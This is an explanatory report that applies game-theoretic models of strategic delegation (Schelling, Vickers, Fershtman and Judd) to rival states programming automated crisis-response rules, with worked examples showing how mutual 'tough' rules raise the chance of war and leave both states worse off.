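# When mutual automation of crisis responses leaves both rival states worse off

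## What is an automated crisis rule, and why might a state make it tougher than itself?

An automated crisis rule is a set of instructions that a state fixes before a confrontation and that determines its response without a new human decision. The instructions may be in software that reads radar tracks and sends out patrols, or in standing orders that an officer has no authority to reconsider. When two rival states both adopt such rules, how well each rule serves its state depends on the other state's rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can analyze this situation with models of strategic delegation. Economists built these models in the 1980s to explain why a firm's owners might want a manager more aggressive than themselves.

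### Two states and a shoal

Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same shoal. Each regards the other's vessels there as an incursion and responds by sending patrol ships. Sending more ships strengthens a state's hold on the shoal, but it also raises the risk of a collision or stray shot for every ship there. As an illustration, suppose each ship is worth 12 points to the state that sends it, minus one point for every ship in the area from either side. A state that sends x ships while its rival sends y then gets x × (12 − x − y) points. This has the same structure as the Cournot model in economics, in which two firms choose how much to produce and every extra unit lowers the price for both.

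The *crisis game* describes this confrontation by what each state can do and what each outcome is worth to it. That worth is the state's *payoff*, which covers everything the state cares about, including the risk of war.

If B sends four ships, A gets 15 by sending three, 16 by sending four and 15 by sending five. Four is A's *best response*, the action that gives it the highest payoff given what B does. The same is true for B, so four ships each is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Each state gets 16. An equilibrium isn't always the best outcome for the pair. Three ships each would bring 18 apiece, but a state that faces three ships can get 20 by sending four, so neither would stay at three. Five ships each would bring only 10 apiece, which is worse for both states than four each, so the comparison doesn't require weighing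 one state's loss against the other's gain.

If B sends six ships instead of four, A's best response falls from four to three. Economists call the two sides' actions *strategic substitutes* when, as here, escalation by one side makes the other's best response milder, and *strategic complements* when it makes that response harsher.

The confrontation now has two steps. In the *delegation stage*, before any incident, the states choose their rules at the same time and then publish them, so each can read the other's. Then an incursion occurs and the rules determine how many ships sail. The state is the *principal*, which sets the instructions and bears the consequences. The *agent* is the person or machine that carries out the instructions, in this case a piece of software.

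The most obvious rule copies the state's own interests. Software following it subtracts the rival's ships from 12 and sends half of what is left, which is the state's own best response. This rule's *toughness*, written t, is zero. A tougher rule assigns each ship a value t points higher than the state does. With t = 3, the software subtracts the rival's ships from 15 instead of 12.

Suppose A publishes a rule with t = 3 while B's rule has t = 0. The only pair of numbers that fits both rules is six ships for A (half of 15 − 3) and three for B (half of 12 − 6). A now gets 6 × 3 = 18, up from 16, and B gets 9.

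A's interests have not changed, and the extra ships would not help A by themselves. If B had still sent four, sending six would have brought A only 12. A gains because B's rule takes A's rule as given and sends one ship fewer, and that reaction is the only reason for A to make its rule tougher than itself.

It also explains why a minister deciding on the day could not get the same result. With three of B's ships at the shoal, A would rather have four or five of its own there (20 points either way) than six. B could foresee that the minister would send fewer than six and would not settle for three, so the rule helps A only if A cannot take it back.

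### Giving up the choice on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose *Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960, argued that a party to a conflict can do better by having fewer options. He granted that the advantage of making one's own responses automatic "seems to be a hard one to swallow". His example is a man who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house and wants it for 16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't get the lower price just by insisting on it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and must forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. A higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must either accept 16,000 or lose the sale.

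The bet works only if the seller sees it and the buyer can't undo it. Even then, if the seller has already bound himself to 19,000, there is no sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post with binding offers, where each may sign before the other's letter arrives and they end up committed to incompatible positions. This happens because neither knows what the other has signed. In the shoal game the states can read each other's rules, so if both lose, there must be another cause.

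A negotiator can also bind himself through an agent, and Schelling describes two ways to do this. The agent may carry visible instructions that are hard to change, like a messenger who has left with a final offer and cannot be reached. Or the agent may have his own motives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. An automated rule with t above zero binds the state in both ways, since the state cannot revise the rule and the rule is set to weigh outcomes differently from the state.

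Schelling supports the point about motives with a small game. Column moves first and Row responds. A bystander, called the agent, happens to receive a payoff from each outcome.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer i** | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
| **Answer ii** | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

If Row answers for himself, he meets I with i and II with ii. Column therefore compares 3 with 5 and plays II, which leaves Row with 1. If Row irrevocably hands his move to the agent, the agent prefers i whatever Column does. Column now compares 3 with 2 and plays I, so Row gets 5. Even if the agent's 2 points come out of Row's winnings, Row keeps 3 instead of the 1 he would get by answering for himself. The agent is no cleverer or better informed than Row. He is useful only because he would answer II with i, which Row would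 never do, though he never has to because Column plays I.

Schelling cites conspicuously handing authority to a military commander of known temperament as a common way to make a threat believable when whoever makes it might hesitate to carry it out. He returned to this idea in the 1960s in *The Art of Commitment*, where he read proposals to give theatre commanders peacetime authority over nuclear weapons as partly an attempt to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. He borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the position a state wants its rival to be in, as the only party still able to stop. He was more doubtful about automation as a general policy. When Nikita Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if American tanks moved on Berlin,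 Schelling allowed that the outburst might intimidate somebody, but he doubted that the United States should rest its own deterrent on a similar ritual.

Political scientists have since considered replacing the commander with a machine. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) treats giving launch authority to a computer as similar to giving it to a lower-ranking officer. It argues that the computer can make the threat even more credible, because a human may balk when retaliation looms, while a computer takes the harm from retaliation into account only if someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz still call such systems incredibly dangerous. Their argument concerns one state threatening another, and a case in which both sides automate needs a model with two principals and two agents.

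### From commanders to managers

Economists supplied that model. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, opens with Schelling's sentence about the commander and then turns to business. A newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market that one firm has to itself. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent earns more by making room than by starting a price war, and the newcomer, who knows this, enters. The incumbent would earn most if nobody entered, so its shareholders may do better with managers who like a fight for its own sake. The newcomer then expects a price war and stays out, and the firm earns more than it would under managers who aimed only at profit.

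In Vickers's example only the incumbent has anything to gain from a pugnacious agent. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, gave the device to both sides. In their model an owner is anyone whose aim is the firm's expected profit, and a manager is someone the owner hires to watch the market and make the decisions in real time. First, both owners choose pay contracts simultaneously, before they know exactly what demand or costs will be. Then the managers, who do know and who also know each other's contracts, compete. Each contract rewards a mixture:

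α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

With α = 1, the manager pursues profit. With α below 1, he acts as if a unit that costs c to make cost only αc. He therefore sells more, and the rival manager, who expects this, sells less. A's manoeuvre at the shoal works the same way. Ignoring (1 − α)c of the cost of each unit leads the manager to the same choices as overvaluing each unit by that amount, so (1 − α)c plays the same role in the firm as t does in the automated rule.

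Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by choosing quantities, both owners reward their managers partly for sales, and both end up with less profit than if they had rewarded profit alone. When firms compete by setting prices, which are strategic complements, owners instead pay managers to compete less aggressively, and both firms gain. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) reported the same split, with quantity competition moving closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

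Such contracts exist. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, quotes 2004 company filings in which General Motors and Ford tied executives' bonuses partly to market share, though he concedes that his evidence is selective. He also traces the idea from Schelling through Vickers to the two 1987 papers.

Carried over to a crisis, the parts correspond like this:

| Competing firms | Rival states |
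|---|---|
| Owner | State |
| Manager | Machine that runs the rule |
| Pay contract | Engagement rule |
| Sales bonus | Toughness, t |
| Quantity produced | Ships sent |
| Profit | The state's own payoff |

### Where the match is weak

No published study appears to make this translation in full, and parts of it are shaky.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners must offer managers at least what they could earn elsewhere, and the contract works because a manager wants the money. Software needs no pay because programmers write t directly into its instructions, so the principal doesn't have to give away a share of the winnings, and the rival has no agent to bribe. In this respect, delegating to software is cheaper than any delegation in the economic models. But a manager in those models always does what his contract implies, and software may not. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and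 International Crises*, warns that autonomous weapons may act in ways that people find difficult or impossible to predict. A state could therefore set t = 3 and get software that does not behave as that value implies.

Firms and states differ more in what they stand to lose. A firm that loses a contest over quantities earns less money, and at worst it can shut down. The shoal game's losses are similarly mild. If each side sends six ships, both states get a payoff of exactly zero, which leaves out the possibility of war. War would be far worse, and the size of that loss affects how tough a rule any state would dare to publish. Games in which one outcome is a disaster, especially chicken, represent this better than a contest modelled on sales.

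Crisis rules are also harder for a rival to learn than managers' contracts. Listed American companies must publish reports on how they pay their executives, which is how Ritz could read them. Fershtman and Judd add that contracts seldom change, so managers would learn one another's incentives by competing repeatedly, and that every owner wants its contract known. Serious crises between two particular states are too rare for either to learn much about the other's rule, and armed forces have good reasons to hide their rules. Leys points out that an autonomous weapon with perfectly predictable behaviour is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think it highly unlikely that states would share the source code of an automated launch system, for fear that an enemy would discover a weakness. They add that if automation brings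 leverage, a state has an incentive to claim falsely that it has automated. Publishing a crisis rule therefore carries a risk that publishing a bonus scheme does not, because B can use the same information that persuades it to send fewer ships to plan an attack.

A gained two extra points at the shoal only because B read the rule and A could not drop it once B had responded. We treat the rules as visible and binding until we examine that assumption separately. B is then as free as A to publish a rule with t = 3.

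## How can two states each gain from a tougher rule and both end up worse off?

If B also publishes a rule with t = 3, five ships each is the only outcome that fits both rules. Each state then gets 10 points, compared with 16 when both rules mirrored their states (t = 0). Going back alone doesn't help, because if A returns to t = 0 while B stays at 3, A gets 9 points, as B did when only A had toughened its rule.

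So each state prefers the tough rule to the mirror rule, but both would prefer that neither had the tough rule. The shoal game is too crude to take this much further. It leaves out war, and because ships come in whole numbers, the tough rule uses three, which is slightly tougher than either state would choose once the other has toughened too.

### Pressure as a chance of war

The following example replaces ships with pressure and adds an explicit chance of war. It is this report's adaptation of the quantity game in Fershtman and Judd, and no published paper appears to contain this version.

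State i, which is either 1 or 2, chooses a level of pressure x_i between 0 and 1. Pressure covers whatever pushes the claim forward and makes an accident more likely, such as more patrols or closer passes. The crisis ends without war with probability 1 − x_1 − x_2. If the two pressures add up to 1 or more, war is certain. When there is no war, state i gets x_i, so a state that pushes harder gains more. War is worth 0 to both. State i's expected payoff is therefore

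x_i (1 − x_1 − x_2)

The idea that states compete by raising a shared risk comes from Schelling's account of brinkmanship, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) restate in *We haven't got but one more day* and then apply to the Cuban missile crisis. A threat of nuclear war is too large for most disputes, so a state scales it down by making the war only possible. No sane leader would choose the war when the moment came, so the leader has to give up control beforehand over whether it happens, while still controlling how likely it is. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath call this "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". In the example, x_i is the part of the risk that state i controls.

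This is the shoal game in different units. Dividing the shoal game's ships by 12 and its points by 144 gives this game, so a toughness of 3 there becomes 1/4 here.

Suppose first that neither state automates. If the rival chooses x_j, a state's best response is again half of what the rival leaves, (1 − x_j)/2. Both states are at a best response only when each chooses 1/3. Each then gets 1/9 (about 0.111), and the chance of war is 67%.

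If each state applied a pressure of 1/4, for example with three ships at the shoal, each would get a payoff of 0.125 and the chance of war would fall to 50%. But neither state would stick to that level.

### What the machines choose

Now each state hands the choice to a machine. State i's machine maximises

x_i (1 − x_1 − x_2) + t_i x_i

which is the state's own payoff plus a bonus of t_i for every unit of pressure. The bonus exists only inside the software, and the state never collects it. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* used the same form for managers, with profit in place of the state's payoff and output in place of pressure. Delbono, Lambertini and Marattin (2015), in *Strategic Delegation under Cost Asymmetry*, prove that such a contract gives the same results as the mixture of profit and sales in Fershtman and Judd's model.

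If the machine raises x_i slightly, its total changes at the rate 1 − 2x_i − x_j + t_i. The machine stops where that rate is zero, which gives its best response:

x_i = (1 + t_i − x_j) / 2

The rival's machine follows the same formula with i and j exchanged. Substituting one into the other gives the pressures that result from any pair of published rules:

x_i = (1 + 2t_i − t_j) / 3

Adding 0.3 to a state's own toughness therefore raises its pressure by 0.2 and lowers the rival's by 0.1. The two don't cancel. Total pressure is (2 + t_1 + t_2)/3, so the chance of war rises by a third of whatever toughness either side adds. State i's payoff, without the machine's bonus, comes to

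(1 + 2t_i − t_j)(1 − t_i − t_j) / 9

### The gain from toughening alone

Suppose state 2 keeps a mirror rule, with t_2 = 0, and state 1 considers a very small toughness, t_1 = 0.025. State 1's machine will then press at 0.35 instead of 0.333. If state 2's pressure stayed at 0.333, state 1 would get 0.1108, a loss of about 0.0003. The loss is small because 1/3 was already the best response, and small deviations from a best response barely lower the payoff. But state 2's machine lowers its pressure to 0.325, so state 1 gets 0.1138. The gain from state 2's lower pressure is about ten times the loss from state 1's deviation.

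State 1 can keep adding toughness until the two balance. State i's payoff rises with t_i as long as 1 − 4t_i − t_j is positive, so its best toughness is

t_i = (1 − t_j) / 4

Against a mirror rule, this gives t_1 = 1/4. State 1 then presses at 1/2 and state 2 at 1/4. State 1's payoff rises to 0.125 and state 2's falls to 0.0625. The chance of war is now 75%, which hurts both states, but state 1 gets half the stake instead of a third if the crisis ends peacefully.

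When state 1 adds one unit of pressure, the rival's machine withdraws half a unit. Each unit of the rival's pressure lowers state 1's payoff by x_1, because it adds one unit to the chance of war and war destroys a gain of x_1. The rival's retreat is therefore worth half of x_1 to state 1, and the best bonus equals that amount, which is 1/4 when x_1 = 1/2.

### When both do it

State 2 can make the same calculation. If both states set t = 1/4, each machine presses at 5/12 and each state gets only 0.069, which corresponds to the 10 points in the shoal game. But 1/4 was the best response to a rival at zero. By the formula above, the best response to a rival at 1/4 is 0.1875, and the best response to 0.1875 is about 0.203. Repeating this leads to 1/5, the only value that is a best response to itself.

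| | State 1's pressure | State 2's pressure | Chance of war | State 1's payoff | State 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither toughens | 1/3 | 1/3 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only state 1 toughens (t = 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Both toughen (t = 1/5) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.080 |

With both at 1/5, each state gets 0.080, less than the 0.111 it got when neither toughened. Both states can read both rules before the crisis begins, so neither misjudges the other or is surprised.

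The next table shows why holding back doesn't help a state, even if it sees this coming. Each state has only two options, a mirror rule or a toughness of 0.2. Each cell gives state 1's payoff first.

| | State 2: t = 0 | State 2: t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: t = 0** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| **State 1: t = 0.2** | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

If state 2 has a mirror rule, state 1 gets 0.124 by toughening its own rule and 0.111 by not toughening. If state 2 has toughened, state 1 gets 0.080 by toughening and 0.071 by not. State 1 does better by toughening either way, and so does state 2, because its position is the same. But when both toughen, each gets 0.080 instead of the 0.111 it would get if neither did. This pattern is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs in the delegation stage. The crisis game itself is different, because a state's best pressure there depends on how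 hard the other is pressing.

If one leader regretted the situation and unilaterally went back to a mirror rule, the chance of war would fall from 80% to 73%, but that leader's state would be worse off by its own measure, scoring 0.071 instead of 0.080. Restraint would benefit a state only under an agreement that bound both.

Publishing first doesn't help much either. Suppose state 2 sees state 1's rule before setting its own. State 1's best choice is then t = 1/3, and state 2's best response is 1/6. The pressures are 1/2 and 1/3, and the chance of war rises to 83%. State 1 gets 0.083, slightly better than 0.080 but still well short of 0.111, and state 2 gets 0.056. Moving first helped at the shoal only because B had no reply, but here state 2 can reply with a tougher rule of its own.

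### The same result for competing firms

In Fershtman and Judd's quantity game, two firms sell the same good. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, and each unit costs c to make. If both managers simply maximise profit, each firm earns

(a − c)² / 9b

Fershtman and Judd then let the owners write contracts that reward sales. Each firm's profit in equilibrium falls to

2(a − c)² / 25b

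With a − c = 1 and b = 1, these profits are 1/9 and 2/25, matching the 0.111 and 0.080 in the pressure example. The second is always 18/25 of the first, so each firm loses 28% of its profit however large the market is. The contracts also match the pressure example. Each owner sets the weight on profit, α, at 1 − (a − c)/(5c), so the firm's counterpart of t, (1 − α)c, is (a − c)/5, or 1/5 in that example's units.

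Their explanation is that hiring a manager can give an owner the advantage of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to an output first and lets its rival adjust, without the owner's firm having to move first in the market. Each manager has a reaction function, a curve that gives the best output for every output the rival might choose. Rewarding sales shifts the curve of the owner's own manager outwards. The rival manager's curve stays where it is, so the point where the two cross slides along it, towards more output for the first firm and less for the second. By choosing the contract, the owner can in effect choose any point on the rival manager's curve.

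In the pressure example, this slide takes the states from 1/3 each to 1/2 for state 1 and 1/4 for state 2. State 1 leads, and state 2's machine must take state 1's rule as given.

But state 2 is also leading state 1's machine, which Fershtman and Judd call "dual leadership". Each owner treats the rival manager's curve as given while the rival owner is moving it. Both curves shift outwards and cross where both firms produce more and earn less. In the pressure example, they cross at 2/5 each. This result depends on the managers reacting to each other, and contracts that simply fix an output would remove each owner's influence over the rival manager. It also depends on the rival reacting by backing off, which is why firms that compete by setting prices reward their managers for restraint.

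Fershtman and Judd count the quantity result as good for efficiency. The contracts reduce the owners' profits, but they also raise total output and lower the price from (a + 2c)/3 to (a + 4c)/5, so customers gain. A regulator might therefore welcome them. In a crisis between states, there are no customers to benefit, so no gain offsets the states' losses. Tougher rules instead raise the chance of war, which endangers the populations of both states and probably of their neighbours.

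Delbono and colleagues checked whether owners would escape the trap if they could first decide whether to use a manager at all. With equal costs and the same scaling, each firm earns 1/9 when neither delegates and 2/25 when both do. When only one delegates, it earns 1/8 and its rival earns 1/16. These are the figures in the first of the two tables above. Delegating raises a firm's profit by 1/72 if the rival has not delegated and by 7/400 if it has, so both delegate and earn less than if neither had. The second table limited each state to a toughness of 0.2 or none, but the trap remained when Delbono and colleagues let each owner choose the best contract for the situation.

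### Unequal rivals

So far the two sides have been identical, and the loss to both depends partly on that. In *Our product is unique*, Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021) model firms whose owners hire managers who overestimate how distinctive the firm's product is. These managers are less ready to cut output when the rival expands. The weaker firm always earns less when both firms delegate than when neither does, but the better firm earns more if its product is sufficiently better and the two products are close substitutes.

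In the formulas in Delbono and colleagues, firms with different costs also both lose as long as the gap between their costs is less than an eighth of the efficient firm's margin, which is *a* minus its own unit cost. With a larger gap, one of them can come out ahead. In a crisis, suppose each unit of pressure directly lowers state 2's payoff by 0.25 whether or not there is a war, perhaps because its ships must come from far away, but does not directly lower state 1's. With mirror rules, state 1 gets 0.174 and state 2 gets 0.028. When both choose their best toughness, state 1 gets 0.180 and state 2 gets 0.005, and the chance of war rises from 58% to 70%.

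Mutual loss is a problem for roughly matched rivals. A state with a large advantage may be right to automate even if it knows its rival will follow. In this example, though, its gain is tiny and the weaker state loses most of what little it had.

### Adding a loss from war

Until now war has been worth 0, no worse than putting on no pressure. Suppose instead that war costs each state an amount L, where 1 is the most a state could gain from the crisis. State i's payoff becomes

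x_i (1 − x_1 − x_2) − L (x_1 + x_2)

and its machine maximises this plus t_i x_i. The machine's best response is now (1 − L + t_i − x_j)/2, so a costlier war makes every machine more cautious. Take L = 0.5. With mirror rules, each side presses at 1/6, and the chance of war is 33%, half of what it was. Each state's payoff is −0.056. The states would be better off without the crisis, but once it has begun neither wants to be the one that stops pressing.

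The loss from war also changes what toughness is worth. A unit of the rival's pressure used to cost state i only its expected gain, x_i. Now it costs x_i + L, since war destroys the gain and adds the loss. The rival's machine still withdraws half a unit for each unit of pressure that state i adds, so the best bonus is (x_i + L)/2. When both states choose this way, each presses at (2 − L)/5, and each has a toughness of

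t = 0.2 + 0.4L

A more damaging war therefore calls for a tougher rule, where toughness is the gap between the rule and the state's own interests. The rule's pressure falls as war becomes more damaging, from 0.4 when L is zero to 0.3 when L is 0.5. But the pressure that the state's own interests would favor falls faster, so the gap widens. This is because the more a state fears war, the more it gains by making the rival back off.

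When L = 0.5, a state that toughens alone does best by choosing t = 0.5. This reduces the rival's pressure to zero and raises the state's own payoff from −0.056, which each gets when neither toughens, to 0, while the rival gets −0.25. When both toughen, each chooses t = 0.4, the chance of war is 60%, and each gets −0.18. A state that then gave up its toughness would get −0.216. If it stopped all pressure, it would get −0.225, because the rival's pressure alone would still carry a 45% chance of war.

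| Loss from war, L | Chance of war, mirror rules | Chance of war, both toughen | Payoff, mirror rules | Payoff, both toughen | Toughness, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | −0.056 | −0.180 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 44% | −0.029 | −0.273 | 0.56 |

The damage from mutual automation grows with L, from 0.031 for each state at L = 0 to four times that at L = 0.5. In the last row, the two states fear war enough to keep its probability at 7% without automation, but mutual automation raises it to 44%.

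The pattern changes once L reaches 1, when each state would lose as much in a war as the whole stake is worth. Mirror rules then apply no pressure. A state that toughened alone would gain nothing, because its rival has no pressure to withdraw. Two mirror rules are therefore an equilibrium, and the chance of war is zero. Two tough rules are also an equilibrium. At L = 1, each state would have t = 0.6, the chance of war would be 40%, and neither could do better by changing its own rule. Which equilibrium the states reach depends on what each expects the other to publish. This less gloomy case may be the more relevant one for nuclear rivals, since each would lose far more in a nuclear war than any shoal is worth.

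*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models how a higher cost of war can lead to bolder behaviour even without automation. Two players share a territory, and each may irrevocably instruct its military to occupy more than its present share. If only one does so, the other can concede or fight, and if both do, they fight. The best demand is the largest one the opponent would rather accept than resist, and it grows as fighting becomes more costly. A higher cost of conflict can therefore tempt both players to make a demand, which can make conflict more likely.

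The pressure example doesn't go that far. Its chance of war falls as L rises in both columns of the table, though much more slowly when both states have toughened. In both models, each state can exploit the other's fear of war. Whether this outweighs the caution that a costly war produces depends on how the crisis works, which differs between the models. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player either makes a demand or doesn't, and has private information about what a demand would cost it. The pressure example has complete information and lets each side ease off by degrees.

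### What the percentages are worth

The example can show which way the chance of war and the payoffs move when one state toughens its rule, and then when both do. Its percentages are not estimates. In the example, two states that have automated nothing face a 67% chance of war, and if real crises were like that there would have been far more wars. The figure is so high because the example assumes that one unit of pressure brings one unit of gain and adds one unit of risk.

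Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumption that the two sides' pressures simply add up. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, gives reasons to doubt this for conventional wars between nuclear powers. In his model, a longer war gives accidents more chances to turn it nuclear, and wars between evenly matched forces last longest. If p is the defender's probability of winning conventionally, the war turns nuclear at a rate n and ends conventionally at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a scaling constant unrelated to the one in the managers' contracts. With n and α both equal to 1, the war turns nuclear 20% of the time when the sides are equal, and about 8% of the time when the defender has a 90% chance of winning conventionally. More force can therefore lower the risk if it makes the fight more one-sided.

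Schram studies the risk that a war turns nuclear, which comes a step later than the risk that a crisis turns into a war. If something similar held for crises, the 75% for a single tough rule would be the least reliable number in the example, because pressures of 1/2 and 1/4 might settle the crisis sooner than pressures of 1/3 each. The 80% for two tough rules would be more reliable, because both states then press harder but remain exactly matched, so the crisis is no more one-sided than before.

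Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) estimated the probability of nuclear war in a real crisis in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, an earlier version of their study of the missile crisis. They took their model's parameters from historical accounts and found that the probability got as high as 60% over the thirteen days. It matches the 60% in the example with L = 0.5 only by coincidence, because that value of L was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Their estimate depends on what historians have written about Kennedy and Khrushchev, and it would change if those accounts did.

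## Which features of a crisis decide whether a tougher rule pays?

In the pressure example, a tougher rule helped because the rival's machine eased off under more pressure. But another rival might respond to its neighbour's mobilisation by mobilising faster, and a tougher rule would then bring on the escalation it was meant to prevent. A short calculation shows whether a state should make its rule tougher or softer.

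### A test for any crisis game

Let U_1 be state 1's payoff in some crisis game, and let x_1 and x_2 be how far the two sides escalate. If state 1 adds a little toughness, both sides' escalation changes, and its payoff changes by

(effect of x_1 on U_1) × (change in x_1) + (effect of x_2 on U_1) × (change in x_2)

When state 1 starts from a mirror rule, the effect of x_1 on U_1 is zero, because its machine has already chosen the x_1 that suits the state best. Only the rival's reaction is left:

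dU_1/dt_1 = (∂U_1/∂x_2) × (dx_2/dt_1), at t_1 = 0

Here ∂U_1/∂x_2 is the effect on state 1 of a small rise in the rival's escalation. It is negative whenever that escalation harms state 1. The other factor, dx_2/dt_1, is how much the rival's escalation changes for each unit of toughness state 1 adds.

In the pressure example both factors are −1/3, so their product is 1/9. A toughness of 0.025 should then gain state 1 about 0.0028. The full calculation gave 0.0026, because state 1 loses a little by pressing harder than is best for it.

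If the rival eases off in response to a tougher rule, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the state gains from toughness. If the rival escalates in turn, the product is negative, and the state gains by setting t below zero, which makes its rule milder than the state itself would be. If the rival doesn't react, the product is zero and a mirror rule is best.

The same reasoning gives the size of the best bonus:

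t_1 = (∂U_1/∂x_2) × r_2

where r_2 is the change in the rival's escalation when state 1's rises by one unit. In the pressure example this is (−x_1) × (−1/2), the half of x_1 found earlier.

The same arithmetic determines whether both states end up better or worse off. Suppose two matched states start from mirror rules and both escalate slightly more. Each loses almost nothing from its own extra escalation but suffers from the other's, so both would gain if both escalated slightly less, however rivals react. But each state chooses its rule to influence its rival. Both therefore escalate more and end up worse off where rivals back off, while both escalate less and end up better off where rivals match.

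| When one side escalates, the other's machine | Rule that pays | Result when two matched states both choose this way |
|---|---|---|
| Eases off (strategic substitutes) | Tougher than the state, t > 0 | Both escalate more and both lose |
| Escalates too (strategic complements) | Milder than the state, t < 0 | Both escalate less and both gain |
| Does not react | Mirror rule, t = 0 | No change |

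Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer made a similar distinction in *Multimarket Oligopoly* for firms that sell in two markets. A firm's actions in one market can change its costs in the other, and so change how its competitors behave there. Whether aggression in the first market is profitable therefore depends partly on whether the competitors' products are strategic substitutes or complements.

A rival that doesn't react at all may be rare, unless it has adopted a fixed rule, which takes the same action whatever the other side does. *What to Maximize If You Must* proves that in almost every game, almost any distortion of a player's goals benefits the player to some extent, because of how opponents respond. The proof concerns which preferences survive in a population, and it doesn't show whether a player should become tougher or milder.

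### Rivals that match

In Fershtman and Judd's price game, two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm sells more when its price falls or its rival's rises. If one firm raises its price, the other's best response is to raise its own, though by less. An owner who wants the rival to raise its price should therefore have a manager who charges more than the owner would.

The contract is the same mixture of profit and sales revenue as before, but with α above 1, so the manager loses pay for each extra pound of sales. A manager on this contract acts as if each unit cost more to make than it does. As an illustration, suppose each unit costs 1 to make and firm i sells

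34 − 2p_i + p_j

units, where p_i is its own price and p_j is its rival's. If both managers pursue profit, both charge 12, sell 22 units and earn 242. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium both owners set α at 2.5, both managers charge 13 and sell 21 units, and each firm earns 252. The highest profit the two could reach by agreeing on a price is about 272, at 17.50.

Fershtman and Judd observe that owners would want to move towards such contracts, since both gain from them. They also point out that the products don't explain the difference from the quantity game, because the owners would again have rewarded sales if these firms had chosen quantities. So the same two rivals, selling the same goods to the same customers, can have reason to be tougher or milder depending on whether they set quantities or prices. Similarly, two states in a crisis might match each other's increases in alert level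 but back off from each other at sea.

The labels for these choices in business economics come from a 1984 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In the teaching notes *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a "top dog" commits to being tough so that its rivals will be soft, and a "fat cat" commits to being soft so that its rivals will be soft too.

Firms' customers pay for the fat cat's success. In a crisis, a comparable pair of rules would make both states escalate less, which would benefit people outside the two governments as well. To see how this might work, suppose x_i is state i's level of readiness, such as the share of its missiles that it keeps fuelled. Let its payoff be

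x_i (1 + x_j/2) − x_i² − 2x_j

The bracket includes x_j because readiness is worth more to a state when its rival is ready too. The burden of staying ready, x_i², grows faster as readiness increases. The last term represents the threat from the rival's readiness. This game, like the pressure example, is invented for illustration.

With a bonus of t_i for each unit of readiness, a machine's best response is

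x_i = (1 + t_i + x_j/2) / 2

so it adds a quarter of a unit for each unit its rival adds. With mirror rules, both states settle at a readiness of 2/3 and each gets −0.89.

One more unit of the rival's readiness harms state i by 2 − x_i/2. The rival reacts by a quarter, so the best t is minus a quarter of that harm, or x_i/8 − 1/2. When both states choose their rules this way, t is −5/11, readiness falls to 4/11, and each state gets −0.43. The table gives the payoffs when each state can choose only a mirror rule or this milder one, with state 1's payoff first.

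| | State 2: t = 0 | State 2: t = −5/11 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: t = 0** | −0.89, −0.89 | −0.48, −0.84 |
| **State 1: t = −5/11** | −0.84, −0.48 | −0.43, −0.43 |

In this table, each state does better with the milder rule, whichever rule the other uses. This is the opposite of the pressure example, and here a state can adopt the milder rule without an agreement.

But a state that softens its rule alone gains only 0.05, while its rival gains 0.41 without changing anything. Each would therefore much rather the other softened first, and a government that also valued relative standing might refuse to soften at all. If neither side had any readiness, both would get 0, but choosing their rules separately takes them only about halfway to that payoff.

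### A rule of restraint in a stag hunt

A state can vary its readiness by degrees, but it usually either attacks or doesn't. The simplest game in which rivals match each other's yes-or-no decisions is the *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each state either restrains itself or attacks. State A's payoff is listed first.

| | B restrains | B attacks |
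|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by attacking. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the states do better under mutual restraint.

The two states may still fail to reach mutual restraint. If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A and attack is worth 2 + p, so A will show restraint only if p is above 2/3. Schelling's example of such fear is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

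Now suppose A publishes a fixed rule of restraint that it can't take back before B chooses. B gets 4 by restraining and 3 by attacking, so it restrains. A also gets 4 and loses nothing by adopting the rule. B's only reason to attack was that A might attack, and A's rule removes that reason.

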